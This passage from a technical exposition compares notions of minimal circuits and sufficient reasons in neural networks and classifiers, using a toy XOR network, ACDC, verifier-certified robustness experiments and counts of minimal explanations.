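| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The output always equals x2, because v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and v6 adds nothing. Here a circuit is faithful only if it outputs x2 on all four inputs. Zeroing a gate is equivalent to deleting it from the sum, because XOR with 0 changes nothing.

Of the 64 sets of gates, 16 are faithful. Eight of them exclude v6: {v1}, {v1, v2, v3}, {v1, v4, v5}, {v1, …, v5}, and the four pairs made of one gate from {v2, v3} and one from {v4, v5}. For example, the pair {v2, v4} computes x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2), which is x2. The other eight are the same sets with v6 added.

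| Circuit | Quasi-minimal | Locally minimal | Subset-minimal | Cardinality-minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v1, …, v6} | yes | no | no | no |
| {v1, …, v5} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v1, v2, v3} | yes | yes | no | no |
| {v2, v4} | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {v1} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, …, v5} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but by their definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one gate changes the output on some input. The whole network is a clear example, because v6 can be removed but none of the other gates can. They also describe v1 as the one essential gate in {v1, …, v5}, although {v2, v4} is sufficient without it.

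A quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of idle components as long as at least one component matters, so the whole network qualifies. Local minimality rules out components that are idle individually, but not groups of components that are idle together, such as v2 and v3 in {v1, v2, v3}. A circuit must therefore be at least subset-minimal to match the minimally sufficient conditions of the regularity theory.

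### Why deletion can stop too early

Dropping features one at a time always ended in a subset-minimal set, but dropping gates one at a time from the XOR network does not. Starting from all six gates, the procedure can drop v6. It keeps each of the others because that gate is 1 on two of the four inputs, and removing it flips the output on those inputs. Deletion therefore stops at {v1, …, v5} in any order, although v1 alone is sufficient. To get further, it would have to remove v2 and v3 together, but it only removes one gate at a time.

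The proof for features relied on monotonicity, meaning that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains members. Circuits are not monotone under zeroing. The circuit {v1} is faithful, but {v1, v2} computes x2 XOR x1, which is wrong whenever x1 is 1. Adding v3 makes the circuit faithful again.

The reason is that "left out" means something different for circuits than for features. When a set of features omits x3, the verifier checks every value x3 could take, and putting x3 back only removes some of those checks. When a circuit omits v2, the test sets v2 to 0. Putting v2 back gives it the value it computes, which the earlier test may not have tried. So a circuit that is faithful under zeroing isn't an implicant in the sense of the first section. The gate v1 gives the right output when the other gates are 0, whereas an implicant guarantees the right output whatever values the other gates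 take. If the omitted gates could take either value, only the complete set of six would pass, because changing any one gate flips an XOR.

One might suspect that this is a peculiarity of XOR. Hadad and colleagues give a second example, from ordinary ReLU arithmetic. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1, and let three hidden units compute relu(x), relu(x) and x. The output is the first minus the second plus the third, which equals x. Removing any one hidden unit changes the output:

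- without the first, it is –x + x = 0;
- without the second, it is x + x = 2x;
- without the third, it is x – x = 0.

Deletion therefore keeps all three units, although the third computes x by itself. The gap between the number of units deletion keeps and the number needed can be arbitrarily large. With 50 such cancelling pairs plus the third unit, the hidden layer has 101 units, and no single unit can be removed even though one would be enough.

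Units that cancel each other exactly are probably rare in trained networks. Approximate cancellation would cause the same problem whenever removing one unit of a pair pushes the output past the tolerance but removing both does not. The power network at 111 avoids this problem because its hidden units have nonnegative activations and feed the output with positive weights. Adding a unit therefore cannot lower the value before the step, so a circuit that outputs "true" still does so when more units are added.

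Local minimality has another odd property. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a forum post, points out that dividing a circuit's components more finely can make a non-minimal circuit minimal, even though smaller pieces give more opportunities to remove something. In the XOR network, if v2 and v3 count as a single component w, the circuit {v1, w} isn't locally minimal, because w can be removed. If w is split into its two gates, the same circuit, now {v1, v2, v3}, is locally minimal. This cannot happen with subset-minimality, because if removing a large component leaves a faithful circuit, then removing all of its pieces leaves that same circuit.

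### Three searches and what they guarantee

Every test of a circuit takes time, especially if a verifier has to prove something about a whole region of inputs. Hadad and colleagues compare procedures by how many tests each one needs for a network with n components.

The fastest algorithm is a binary search from Adolfi and colleagues. It orders the components arbitrarily and tests the network without the first half of them. If the remaining circuit is faithful, the search removes more components from the front of the list, and otherwise fewer, halving the interval each time. It ends with a number k such that removing the first k components leaves a faithful circuit but removing the first k + 1 does not. Component k + 1 is then a breaking point, so the circuit left after removing the first k is quasi-minimal.

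On the XOR network, the result of the binary search depends heavily on the order of the gates. With the order v1 to v6, the search first tries removing v1, v2 and v3, then v1 alone. Both removals fail, so it returns the whole network. With the order v1, v3, v5, v6, v2, v4, removing the first three gates leaves a faithful circuit, and so does removing the first four. Removing a fifth fails, so the search returns {v2, v4}. This circuit is subset-minimal, and deleting gates one at a time could never have reached it. The binary search reached it by removing several gates at once, but it succeeded only because of the order, and such success is not guaranteed.

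The second procedure is the single deletion pass, which uses n tests. For an arbitrary test, its guarantee is weak. Hadad and colleagues prove that the circuit it returns is faithful, and that the circuit was quasi-minimal at some point during the pass. The final circuit may not be quasi-minimal, because a component that was indispensable when tested may become superfluous after later deletions.

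Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed fixes this. The result is locally minimal because every single removal failed in the last pass. In the worst case, each pass removes only one component, so the number of tests is n + (n – 1) + … + 1, or n(n + 1)/2.

| Procedure | Tests for n components | At most, for 34 components | Guarantee for any test | Guarantee for a monotone test |
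|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about log2 n | 6 | quasi-minimal | quasi-minimal |
| One deletion pass | n | 34 | faithful; passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | subset-minimal |
| Repeated passes | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | locally minimal | subset-minimal |

The last column follows from the argument already given for features. With a monotone test, a single pass ends in a subset-minimal circuit, so further passes delete nothing. Local minimality and subset-minimality are then equivalent. If a locally minimal circuit had a faithful proper subset, one could remove a single component outside that subset and, by monotonicity, the remaining circuit would still be faithful, contradicting local minimality.

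Hadad and colleagues prove that a test is monotone if it lets the left-out components take every value that some region of inputs can give them, instead of setting them to zero, and two conditions hold. The region must include all the inputs on which the test compares the circuit with the network, and any values that two groups of components can take separately must also be able to occur together. Then, when a circuit gains a component, the test has already tried the value that component computes, so testing the larger circuit adds no new case.

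The second condition is hard to meet. The XOR network fails it because v2 and v3 are always equal, so v2 = 1 with v3 = 0 never occurs. Monotonicity also fails. If the left-out gates take their values from a second input, {v1} is faithful, since v2 still cancels v3 and v4 still cancels v5. But {v1, v2} isn't faithful, because v2 now follows the first input and v3 the second.

### What the best-known automated method delivers

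Until 2023, researchers mostly searched for circuits in language models by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC, which the field overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still uses to explain automated discovery. ACDC makes a single deletion pass over connections instead of components, working from the output back towards the input. At each connection, it replaces the value that passes along it, usually with the value from a different prompt. It then measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. If removing the connection raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently.

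One test of ACDC used GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model tends to complete with a number greater than 17. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

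This is good evidence that ACDC finds relevant connections, but agreement with a hand-made circuit does not test minimality. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. Its running time grows moderately with the size of the network, and they prove that finding minimal circuits within a size limit is a much harder kind of problem. They use this to explain complaints that automatically discovered circuits often fail on inputs outside the test set, contain parts that do nothing, and change a good deal with the task and the settings. Conmy and colleagues themselves report that ACDC failed at some settings and that, in one case, the order in which it visited the connections affected the result.

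Even quasi-minimality is less secure than it sounds, for two reasons. First, ACDC makes a single pass, so it has only the weak guarantee in the table. Second, its rule compares each candidate's divergence with that of the current circuit, not with a fixed limit. A hundred removals that each add slightly less than τ could raise the divergence by almost 100τ in total, and the rule would permit all of them. The final circuit's faithfulness therefore has to be checked separately after the search.

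### Blocking sets and a lower bound on size

A subset-minimal circuit may be much larger than the smallest one. For features, a smallest reason is a smallest hitting set of the contrastive explanations. Hadad and colleagues found that a smallest circuit is likewise a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets. A blocking set is a set of components such that no circuit that leaves out all of them is faithful. Adolfi and colleagues call this a "necessary circuit" and define it as a set that shares a component with every sufficient circuit.

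Every faithful circuit must therefore hit every blocking set, meaning that it shares at least one component with each. If the test is monotone, a smallest set that hits every blocking set is a cardinality-minimal circuit. Likewise, a smallest set that hits every faithful circuit is a smallest blocking set, and its size is the fewest components one would have to disable to break every such circuit. In the power network at 111, removing h1 or h2 alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. The only blocking set is {h1, h2}, so the smallest hitting sets are {h1} and {h2}, and both pass the test.

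To find blocking sets, the algorithm removes single components from the whole network, then pairs, then triples, and records each set whose removal breaks faithfulness. As in the search for smallest reasons, it then tests a smallest set that contains at least one component from each recorded set. If that set is faithful, no faithful circuit is smaller. If it isn't, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

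One test per candidate is enough only if the test is monotone, because monotonicity ensures that if the whole network fails without certain components, every smaller circuit without them fails too. The test is not monotone in the XOR network. Removing v1 from the whole network breaks faithfulness, so the algorithm would record {v1} as a blocking set, even though {v2, v4} is faithful without v1. It would also record {v2}, {v3}, {v4} and {v5}. The smallest set that hits all five recorded sets is {v1, …, v5}. It passes the test, so the algorithm would return it as the smallest possible circuit, although the true minimum is one gate.

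Hadad and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with 95.2% accuracy. They treated all 34 of its neurons as components: 13 and 11 in the hidden layers and 10 in the output layer. For each of 50 images, they required a circuit's score for the correct digit to stay within 2.0 of the full network's. The verifier had to prove this for every image close to the original, with the left-out neurons taking their values from a slightly larger neighbourhood of images. They searched only for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gives up to 6,579 candidates per image (34 single neurons, 561 pairs and 5,984 triples). Each test had a limit of 30 seconds. The tests are independent, so 14 processes could run them in parallel. A deletion pass can't be run this way because each test depends on the result of the one before.

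The other procedures never found a circuit smaller than the lower bound for its image. In some runs the single deletion pass matched the bound, which would make its circuit the smallest possible, and in others the hitting set itself passed the test. The binary search was the fastest but found the largest circuits. The deletion pass took longer and found smaller ones, and the blocking-set method was the slowest. Hadad and colleagues excluded one image because, with the neighbourhoods and tolerance used, the test passed even with every neuron left out of the circuit.

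How far the lower bound can be trusted depends on whether the test was monotone for this network. The first of the two conditions held, because the neighbourhood for left-out neurons contained the one for inputs. It is doubtful that the second held, because the left-out neurons took their values from a single image at a time, and neurons that read the same pixels cannot take every combination of values. No circuit fell below its bound, but this is weak support for the bound because the XOR network would pass the same check. Deletion always returns five gates in that network, and the mistaken bound is also five.

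## Sufficient over which cases

A set of parts is sufficient for an output if it guarantees that output in all cases, so the verdict depends on which cases count. In the power network, h1 alone was enough at the input 111 but not at 001. Anyone who claims that a circuit is sufficient has to settle three things:

- the inputs on which the circuit must match the network, which may be one input, a sample, a whole neighbourhood, every possible input or only the realistic ones;
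- the replacement values for the components outside the circuit;
- whether those components take their values together, all from the same other input, or independently of each other.

### Matching the network over a region

Most searches compare a circuit with the network on a sample of inputs, which leaves open what happens between them. Hadad and colleagues define two kinds of robustness that cover a continuous region Z of inputs instead. Write f_G for the output of the whole network, f_C for the output of the circuit and δ for the tolerance. A circuit C is input-robust over Z if, with the left-out components fixed at values α,

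|f_C(z | α) – f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z.

It is patching-robust over Z if, at each of a few chosen inputs x,

|f_C(x | α) – f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every α that the left-out components jointly take on some input in Z.

Input robustness varies the input and keeps the replacement values constant. Patching robustness varies the replacement values and keeps the input constant.

In the power network, the value before the final step is h1 + h2 – 0.5, where h1 = relu(x1 + x2 – 1) and h2 = x3. At the input 110, the circuit {h1}, with h2 set to zero, gives 0.5, the same as the network, so testing only that input would show no error. If each feature can move by up to 0.1 while staying between 0 and 1, the circuit's error is exactly x3, which can reach 0.1. The circuit is therefore input-robust for a tolerance of 0.1 but not for one of 0.05.

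At 111, the same circuit with h2 set to zero gives 0.5, while the network gives 1.5. Yet the circuit is patching-robust over a region of the same size for a tolerance of 0.1, because h2 then takes a value between 0.9 and 1. Even the empty circuit is patching-robust there for a tolerance of 0.3, since the output stays between 1.2 and 1.5 when h1 is between 0.8 and 1 and h2 is between 0.9 and 1. When Z is a small neighbourhood of x, the left-out components keep nearly the same values they have at x. Patching robustness then shows that the output changes little under small disturbances to those components, which is much weaker than showing that the circuit works without them.

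### Certifying two networks at once

A verifier checks whether any input in a given region leads a single network to an output in a forbidden set. Robustness compares two networks, so Hadad and colleagues join them into one, which they call a siamese encoding. For input robustness, they copy the circuit, fix the copy's left-out components at constants, and connect the copy and the original network to the same input layer. The joint network has the outputs of both, and the forbidden set contains every output in which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than δ.

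Because the circuit and the network share an input layer, the verifier compares them on the same input. In the region around 110, the network's value lies between 0.3 and 0.6 and the circuit's between 0.3 and 0.5. These ranges alone would allow a difference of up to 0.3, but both halves of the joint network receive the same x1 and x2, so the largest actual difference is 0.1.

For patching robustness, the full network receives z, which can be anything in Z, and the circuit receives the fixed input x. Each component missing from the circuit takes its value from the full network. The verifier compares the circuit's score with the full network's score on x, which is a known number. To certify both kinds of robustness at once, Hadad and colleagues use three copies of the network. One supplies the replacement values, one supplies the reference score, and one runs the circuit.

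### The XOR network under four rules

The six-gate XOR network shows how much the replacement rule matters. Its gates compute v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2 and v6 = 0, and the output is always x2. Hadad and colleagues analyse it only with left-out gates set to zero, and 16 of the 64 sets of gates pass under that rule. The results below for other rules are not from a published source, but readers can check them by hand.

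Suppose first that all the left-out gates take their values from one other input x′, as in the definition of patching robustness, and that the circuit must be right for every pair of x and x′. The same 16 sets pass:

- Any set that passes must pass when x′ is 00. All six gates are 0 on that input, so this case is the same as zeroing.
- If a set passes under zeroing, its gates XOR to x2 on every input. All six gates also XOR to x2, so the left-out ones XOR to 0 on every input, and it makes no difference which x′ supplies their values.

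So {v1} passes and {v1, v2} still fails, for example with x = 10 and x′ = 00, where the output is 1 instead of 0.

Now let every left-out gate take any value that it has on some input, independently of the others. Each of v1 to v5 is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others, so any of them can flip if left out, and the output flips with it. v6 can be left out because it is always 0. Only {v1, …, v5} and the whole network pass, so the first is the only minimal set. If v6 could also take the value 1, which it never computes, only the whole network would pass. The minimal set includes v2 and v3, which cancel each other in every undisturbed run.

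Under a fourth rule, the network stays intact, and a set of kept gates passes if their values determine the output across the four runs that can occur. These are the 50 sets that contain v1, or at least one of v2 and v3 together with at least one of v4 and v5.

| Values of the left-out gates | Sets that pass | Minimal sets | {v1, v2} | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 16 | {v1} and four pairs such as {v2, v4} | fails | no |
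| all from one other input | 16 | the same five | fails | no |
| each varies independently | 2 | {v1, …, v5} | fails | yes |
| only those of real runs | 50 | the same five as under zeroing | passes | yes |

The two monotone rules give opposite results for v2 and v3. Under independent variation, v2 and v3 are both indispensable, because a fault in either would corrupt the output. Across the real runs, v1 makes them both superfluous. The rule about real runs has its own weakness, because a gate that computed x2 but fed into nothing would also pass by itself. Such a gate would be like the silent alarm, which guarantees that the city has power without supplying any.

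### Complete variation in networks and in brains

Hadad and colleagues give a condition for monotone tests that they call being "closed under concatenation", which requires values that occur separately to also occur together on some input. The XOR network violates this condition.

{v1, v2} fails when v2 = 1, which the circuit computes on x = 10, is combined with v3 = 0, which comes from x′ = 00. The test of {v1} did not include this combination because no single input produces it. If the activations were closed under concatenation, the test would have included it, and {v1} would have failed too. Independent variation adds the missing combinations, which makes the test monotone but also makes {v1} fail.

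The condition is even stricter than the XOR example suggests. In a network with several layers, the first layer's activations determine the second's. The first layer's values on one input can therefore occur with the second layer's values on another only if the second layer has the same values on both inputs. So when every unit counts as a component, the condition can hold only if everything after the first layer is constant over the region. The digit network has several layers of components, so the theorem does not cover Hadad and colleagues' test on it.

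One could restore the guarantee by calculating, layer by layer, a range of values for each left-out component. Each range would have to include every value the component could compute as the components before it vary freely within their own ranges. A component added to the circuit would then always compute a value that the test had already covered. As in the XOR network, the ranges would admit combinations of values that no input produces, and the circuits would grow because they would have to be sufficient for those combinations too.

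Philosophers encountered this problem when studying brains, where parts that cause one another don't vary freely. *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference* (Harbecke, 2018) describes a hypothetical mechanism of seven activities in which F2 causes F4 and F4 causes F7. If an experimenter blocks F2 but triggers F7 by some other means, the behaviour that signals the phenomenon doesn't change, because it depends on F7. F2 then looks irrelevant although it is a constituent.

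His solution, independent instantiability, is to test only sets in which no member is a direct or indirect effect of another. He calls such a set a slice of the mechanism when all its members belong to one mechanism. The seven activities have five largest sets of this kind, and testing each separately yields five minimally sufficient conditions, such as one containing F1, F2 and F3 and another containing F5 and F7. Together these conditions identify all seven activities as constituents, whereas a single condition containing all seven would not be minimal.

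A layer of a neural network is a slice in this sense because units in the same layer do not affect each other. The power network has four maximal sets that satisfy the condition: {x1, x2, x3}, {h1, h2}, {h1, x3} and {x1, x2, h2}. Closure under concatenation fails across layers for the same reason that Harbecke excludes causes and their effects from one table. He concedes that his method cannot itself discover which parts are causally independent, but a network's wiring diagram shows this.

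His condition is weaker than closure in one respect, because it allows parts that share a cause. In the XOR network, v2 and v3 do not affect each other, but both copy x1, so they never differ. Harbecke deals with such cases in a footnote by assuming that the experimenter changes each part directly instead of through the common cause, which amounts to varying the parts independently. By his difference tests, each of v1 to v5 would therefore matter in the XOR network, including the two pairs that cancel.

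### Circuits that match on three images

Hadad and colleagues measured how much a test on a few inputs can miss. They used four image networks: one for handwritten digits (MNIST), one for photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), one for German traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the digit network and filters in the others. For each network, they drew at least 100 batches of three images that the network handled correctly and looked for one circuit per batch.

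They ran the single deletion pass twice for each batch, setting left-out components to zero. The sampled version removed a component if the circuit's score for the correct class stayed within δ of the network's on the three images. TaxiNet has a single output, which they compared directly. The certified version removed a component only if the verifier proved this for every image in the neighbourhoods of those three, where each input value may change by up to ε. They then used the verifier to check the circuits from the sampled version over the same neighbourhoods.

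| Network | Components | ε | δ | Sampled: size | Sampled: time | Sampled: faithful over the neighbourhood | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

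The certified circuits were all faithful over the whole neighbourhood, as the search method guarantees, but only a low share of the sampled circuits were. The certified circuits were only about one to three components larger on average, though they took minutes to compute instead of a fraction of a second. On the digits, the certified circuit was roughly the sampled circuit with some neurons added. At every radius, on average fewer than one neuron in the sampled circuit was missing from the certified one.

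The share of sampled circuits that held depends heavily on the radius. On the digits, 46.0% held at a radius of 0.005 and none at 0.05. At 0.05 the certified circuits needed 28.8 of the 34 neurons, so the guarantee covered more cases but the circuits included most of the network. Hadad and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their statement that even infinitesimal perturbations break the sampled circuits, since 62.2% of the sampled TaxiNet circuits held at a radius of 0.001 and 73.7% of the CIFAR-10 circuits at 0.007.

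The share of sampled circuits that hold over the neighbourhood also depends on how agreement is measured. On the digits, when Hadad and colleagues required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, the sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73.0% held. When they instead required all ten scores to change by at most 4.0, the circuits averaged 25.6 neurons and 6.0% held. Loosening the tolerance δ does not reliably increase the share. Raising δ from 0.5 to 3.0 on the digits increased it from 15.6% to 34.0%, but raising δ from 0.5 to 1.2 on TaxiNet reduced it from 32.1% to 6.1%. A plausible reason is that a looser tolerance lets the search remove more components, until the circuit again only just passes.

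A circuit fails if there is a single bad image in the neighbourhood, and the verifier searches for such images. The 9.5% for TaxiNet therefore means that about nine out of ten circuits are not sufficient for every image near the three. It does not mean that circuits go wrong on nine out of ten ordinary images there.

In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the three images fixed and varied the replacement values. They found circuits by setting left-out components to zero, or to their mean over 100 training images, then checked whether the circuits were patching-robust. They compared these circuits with ones that the verifier had certified at every step of the search.

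| Network | Zeroing: size | Zeroing: robust | Mean: size | Mean: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

These shares leave out circuits that the verifier could not decide in time. Such cases made up at most 5% of the total in the experiment on inputs, but 12% for the digits and 31% for CIFAR-10 here. The share for zeroing on CIFAR-10 would be 63% if all the undecided circuits were robust and 32% if none were.

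On the digits, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, although they have a stronger guarantee. They may be smaller because, as the power network at 111 suggests, setting a neuron to zero can change its value a great deal, whereas drawing the value from a nearby image changes it only slightly. The search for a certified circuit can then leave out more neurons. The certified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 23.2 at 0.05. A small patching-robust circuit may therefore reflect a narrow range of replacement values more than a division of labour inside the network.

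### Only realistic inputs

Widening the set of cases makes sufficient sets larger, and some of the added cases may be impossible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, exclude impossible cases by treating the classifier as undefined on inputs that violate a known constraint. They call a conjunction an implicant if it guarantees the output on all the remaining inputs.

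Suppose the operator of the wind farm in the power example only runs it when the wind blows. The rows 100 and 101 then never occur. At the input 111, there are three ways to treat them:

- If one ignores the constraint and keeps f as it is, the minimal reasons are {x1, x2} and {x3}.
- If one leaves f undefined on the impossible rows, the minimal reasons are {x1} and {x3}, because the wind farm now runs only when there is wind.
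- If one counts the impossible rows as power cuts, the minimal reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}.

Gorji and Rubin prove that when f is left undefined on impossible inputs, every reason that ignores the constraint contains one that respects it, so reasons never get longer. They also show that existing software can compute these reasons by explaining the function "if the input is possible, then f" in place of f, which counts impossible inputs as positive. Sufficiency also stays monotone, so one deletion pass still ends in a subset-minimal reason.

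Their case studies use decision trees, one of which predicts the outcome for patients with head injuries from 6,945 records, with age groups and other categories coded as separate yes-or-no variables. For one patient, the tree's own rule has five conditions. The minimal reason that ignores the coding has four, two of which are that the patient is not in the sixth or seventh age group. Since nobody is in two age groups, "in the first age group" can replace both, which gives a reason with three conditions that covers fewer patients.

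The other tree classifies whether the player with the crosses has won a game of noughts and crosses. One board has crosses along the top row and noughts in the two bottom corners. When Gorji and Rubin admit only boards that legal play can produce, one minimal reason for "crosses won" is that the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty and the bottom right has a nought. This reason guarantees the win but includes no crosses. Similarly, the reason in the power example omits the wind, even though the wind farm needs it. A reason that relies on constraints can be shorter because one fact carries information about another, so it need not include what brings about the outcome.

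The XOR network's 50 sets come from applying this same restriction to gates, since only four combinations of gate values ever occur. For images, nobody can write the constraint as a formula, so *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) assumes a second classifier π that accepts realistic inputs and rejects the rest. A set S is a sufficient reason at v if f outputs f(v) on every input that π accepts and that agrees with v on S.

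This can make explanation much harder. Amir and colleagues prove, under mild conditions that the usual types of model meet, that explaining f relative to π is at least as hard as explaining π. Recognising a realistic image is often harder than classifying one, so π may well be a neural network even when f is simple. For example, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier, but if π is a neural network, the same task becomes as hard in the worst case as finding smallest reasons for neural networks.

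If f is a neural network, adding π does not make the worst case harder, because one can build a single network that computes "if π accepts, then f" and explain that. This does not work for linear classifiers, assuming P ≠ NP. Obtaining a good π is still difficult. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that in practice π only approximates the realistic inputs. A proof relative to π does not cover realistic inputs that π wrongly rejects, and any of these may be a counterexample.

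### Sufficient in most cases

One can also keep all the cases but require only that the output stay the same for at least a given share of the ways to fill in the other features. This probabilistic version of sufficiency is close to the criterion used in Anchor. Researchers call a set that meets the threshold a δ-relevant set, where δ is now the required share and not a tolerance.

At the input 110 in the power example, fixing x1 leaves four ways to fill in x2 and x3, and the city has power in three of them, so {x1} passes a threshold of 70%. The larger set {x1, x3} fails, because with the nuclear plant down, power depends on the wind and the share falls to 50%. Probabilistic sufficiency is therefore not monotone, even for features, and the deletion procedure is no longer guaranteed to return a minimal set. If it tests x1, x2 and x3 in that order, it keeps x1 and x2, because dropping either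 while x3 is still fixed lowers the share to 50%. It then drops x3 and returns {x1, x2}, although {x1} alone passes.

Checking a set also requires counting. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, but calculating the share requires knowing how many there are. Amir and colleagues list this counting problem as intractable in the worst case even for linear classifiers, although it is easy for decision trees.

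Choosing the cases can also mean choosing how probable each one is. The 75% for {x1} assumes that all four cases are equally likely. If the wind blows half the time and, independently, the nuclear plant is up 95% of the time, the 75% becomes 97.5%. Amir and colleagues leave such distributions out of their analysis because a formal explanation is either valid or not, so each case must either count or not count.

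Sampling can support a probabilistic claim if the sample is large enough and was not used in the search. If a circuit agrees with the network on 300 fresh random inputs, one can be 95% confident that it disagrees on no more than about 1% of inputs from the same source. With three inputs, the bound is 63%. Even that would be too optimistic for the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling, because the search kept only circuits that agreed with the network on the three sampled images.

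## When there are many minimal sets

At the input 111 in the power example, the deletion procedure returns either {x1, x2} or {x3}, depending on the order, so a user who sees only one of them gets half of the explanation. Two sets are easy to report together, but with thousands one needs some summary of where each feature stands. There are three natural ways to count a feature as part of the explanation:

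- it belongs to at least one minimal set;
- it belongs to every minimal set;
- it belongs to a smallest set.

At the input 111, every feature passes the first test, none passes the second, and only x3 passes the third. At 110, the only minimal reason is {x1, x2}, so x1 and x2 pass all three tests and x3 passes none.

In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one minimal reason and necessary if it occurs in all of them. The terms come from earlier work on abduction, in which Eiter and Gottlob (1995) studied which hypotheses appear in some or all of the minimal explanations of an observation. "Necessary" here concerns the minimal reasons for a single input, whereas a minimally necessary disjunction must cover every case in which the outcome occurs.

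*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) defines "relevant" and "necessary" relative to a chosen family of explanations, so the terms can also be applied to the smallest reasons alone. In its example, a decision tree recognises Cattleya orchids by four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the side of an old one. A plant with all four has two minimal reasons, {fragrant, sympodial} and {leaves, large, sympodial}. Across these two reasons, all four features are relevant and sympodial growth is necessary, but the smallest reason contains only fragrance and sympodial growth.

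Audemard and colleagues also measure a feature's "explanatory importance", the share of minimal reasons that contain it. The share is 1 for sympodial growth and 1/2 for the other three features. But features with the same score can still differ. At 111 in the power example, all three features score 1/2, although x3 guarantees power by itself and x1 does not.

### Deciding whether a feature is relevant or necessary

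One call to a verifier is enough to check whether a feature t is necessary, because t is necessary if and only if all the other features together are insufficient. If they are sufficient, the deletion procedure can shrink them to a minimal reason without t. If they are insufficient, every set without t is also insufficient, because sufficiency is monotone.

Determining whether a feature t is relevant takes a search. Huang and colleagues prove that if a set X is sufficient but X without t is not, then every minimal reason inside X contains t, because a reason inside X that lacked t would make X without t sufficient. Finding such an X therefore shows that t is relevant. With n features, 2^(n – 1) sets contain t, but most of them need no test because each failed candidate rules out others.

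Their algorithm for this covers classifiers whose output never falls when a feature rises, such as f. Suppose there is a fourth feature x4, whether it is a weekday, that has no effect on the power supply. At the input 1111 the search for a witness for x4 might go like this:

1. {x4} is insufficient. The next candidates must include x1, x2 or x3.
2. {x3, x4} is sufficient, but so is {x3}. Larger sets would not need x4 either, so the next candidates must leave out x3.
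3. {x1, x4} is insufficient, so the next candidates must include x2.
4. {x2, x4} is insufficient, so they must also include x1.
5. {x1, x2, x4} is sufficient, but so is {x1, x2}. No candidate is left.

Testing five of the eight possible candidates proves that x4 is irrelevant. For x1, the search can stop at {x1, x2}, because that set is sufficient and {x2} is not.

For these classifiers, each test only requires running the classifier on two inputs, one with the free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. A neural network generally needs a verifier instead. *Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the approach to other classifiers. On random forests, which combine many decision trees, the extended method was orders of magnitude faster than general solvers for formulas that mix "for all" and "there exists".

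### Counting and listing minimal reasons

The number of minimal reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. For example, suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when at least 10 of its 20 yes-or-no features are 1. If all 20 are 1, every set of ten features is a minimal reason, so there are 184,756 of them. Keeping only the smallest ones does not reduce the number, because they all have ten features.

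A whole function can have still more prime implicants, since any one input makes only some of them true. De Colnet and Marquis (2023) note in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* that some functions of n variables have on the order of 3^n/n of them, which for large n is far more than the 2^n possible inputs.

Large numbers of minimal sets also occur in practice. Audemard and colleagues trained decision trees on 90 datasets and analysed up to 100 inputs per tree. The trees turn numerical data into yes-or-no features, such as whether a value exceeds a threshold. The table gives medians per input for four of the datasets.

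| Dataset | Minimal reasons | Smallest reasons | Contrastive explanations | Relevant features | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 16 | 2 | 13 | 16 | 3 |
| Recidivism | 10,387 | 2 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| Spambase (junk email) | 15,712 | 4 | 50 | 68 | 9 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 14,849,376 | 32 | 62 | 93.5 | 8 |

One image of a digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal reasons, and some of them differed on many pixels. For such an input, we can infer little about the other reasons from a single one.

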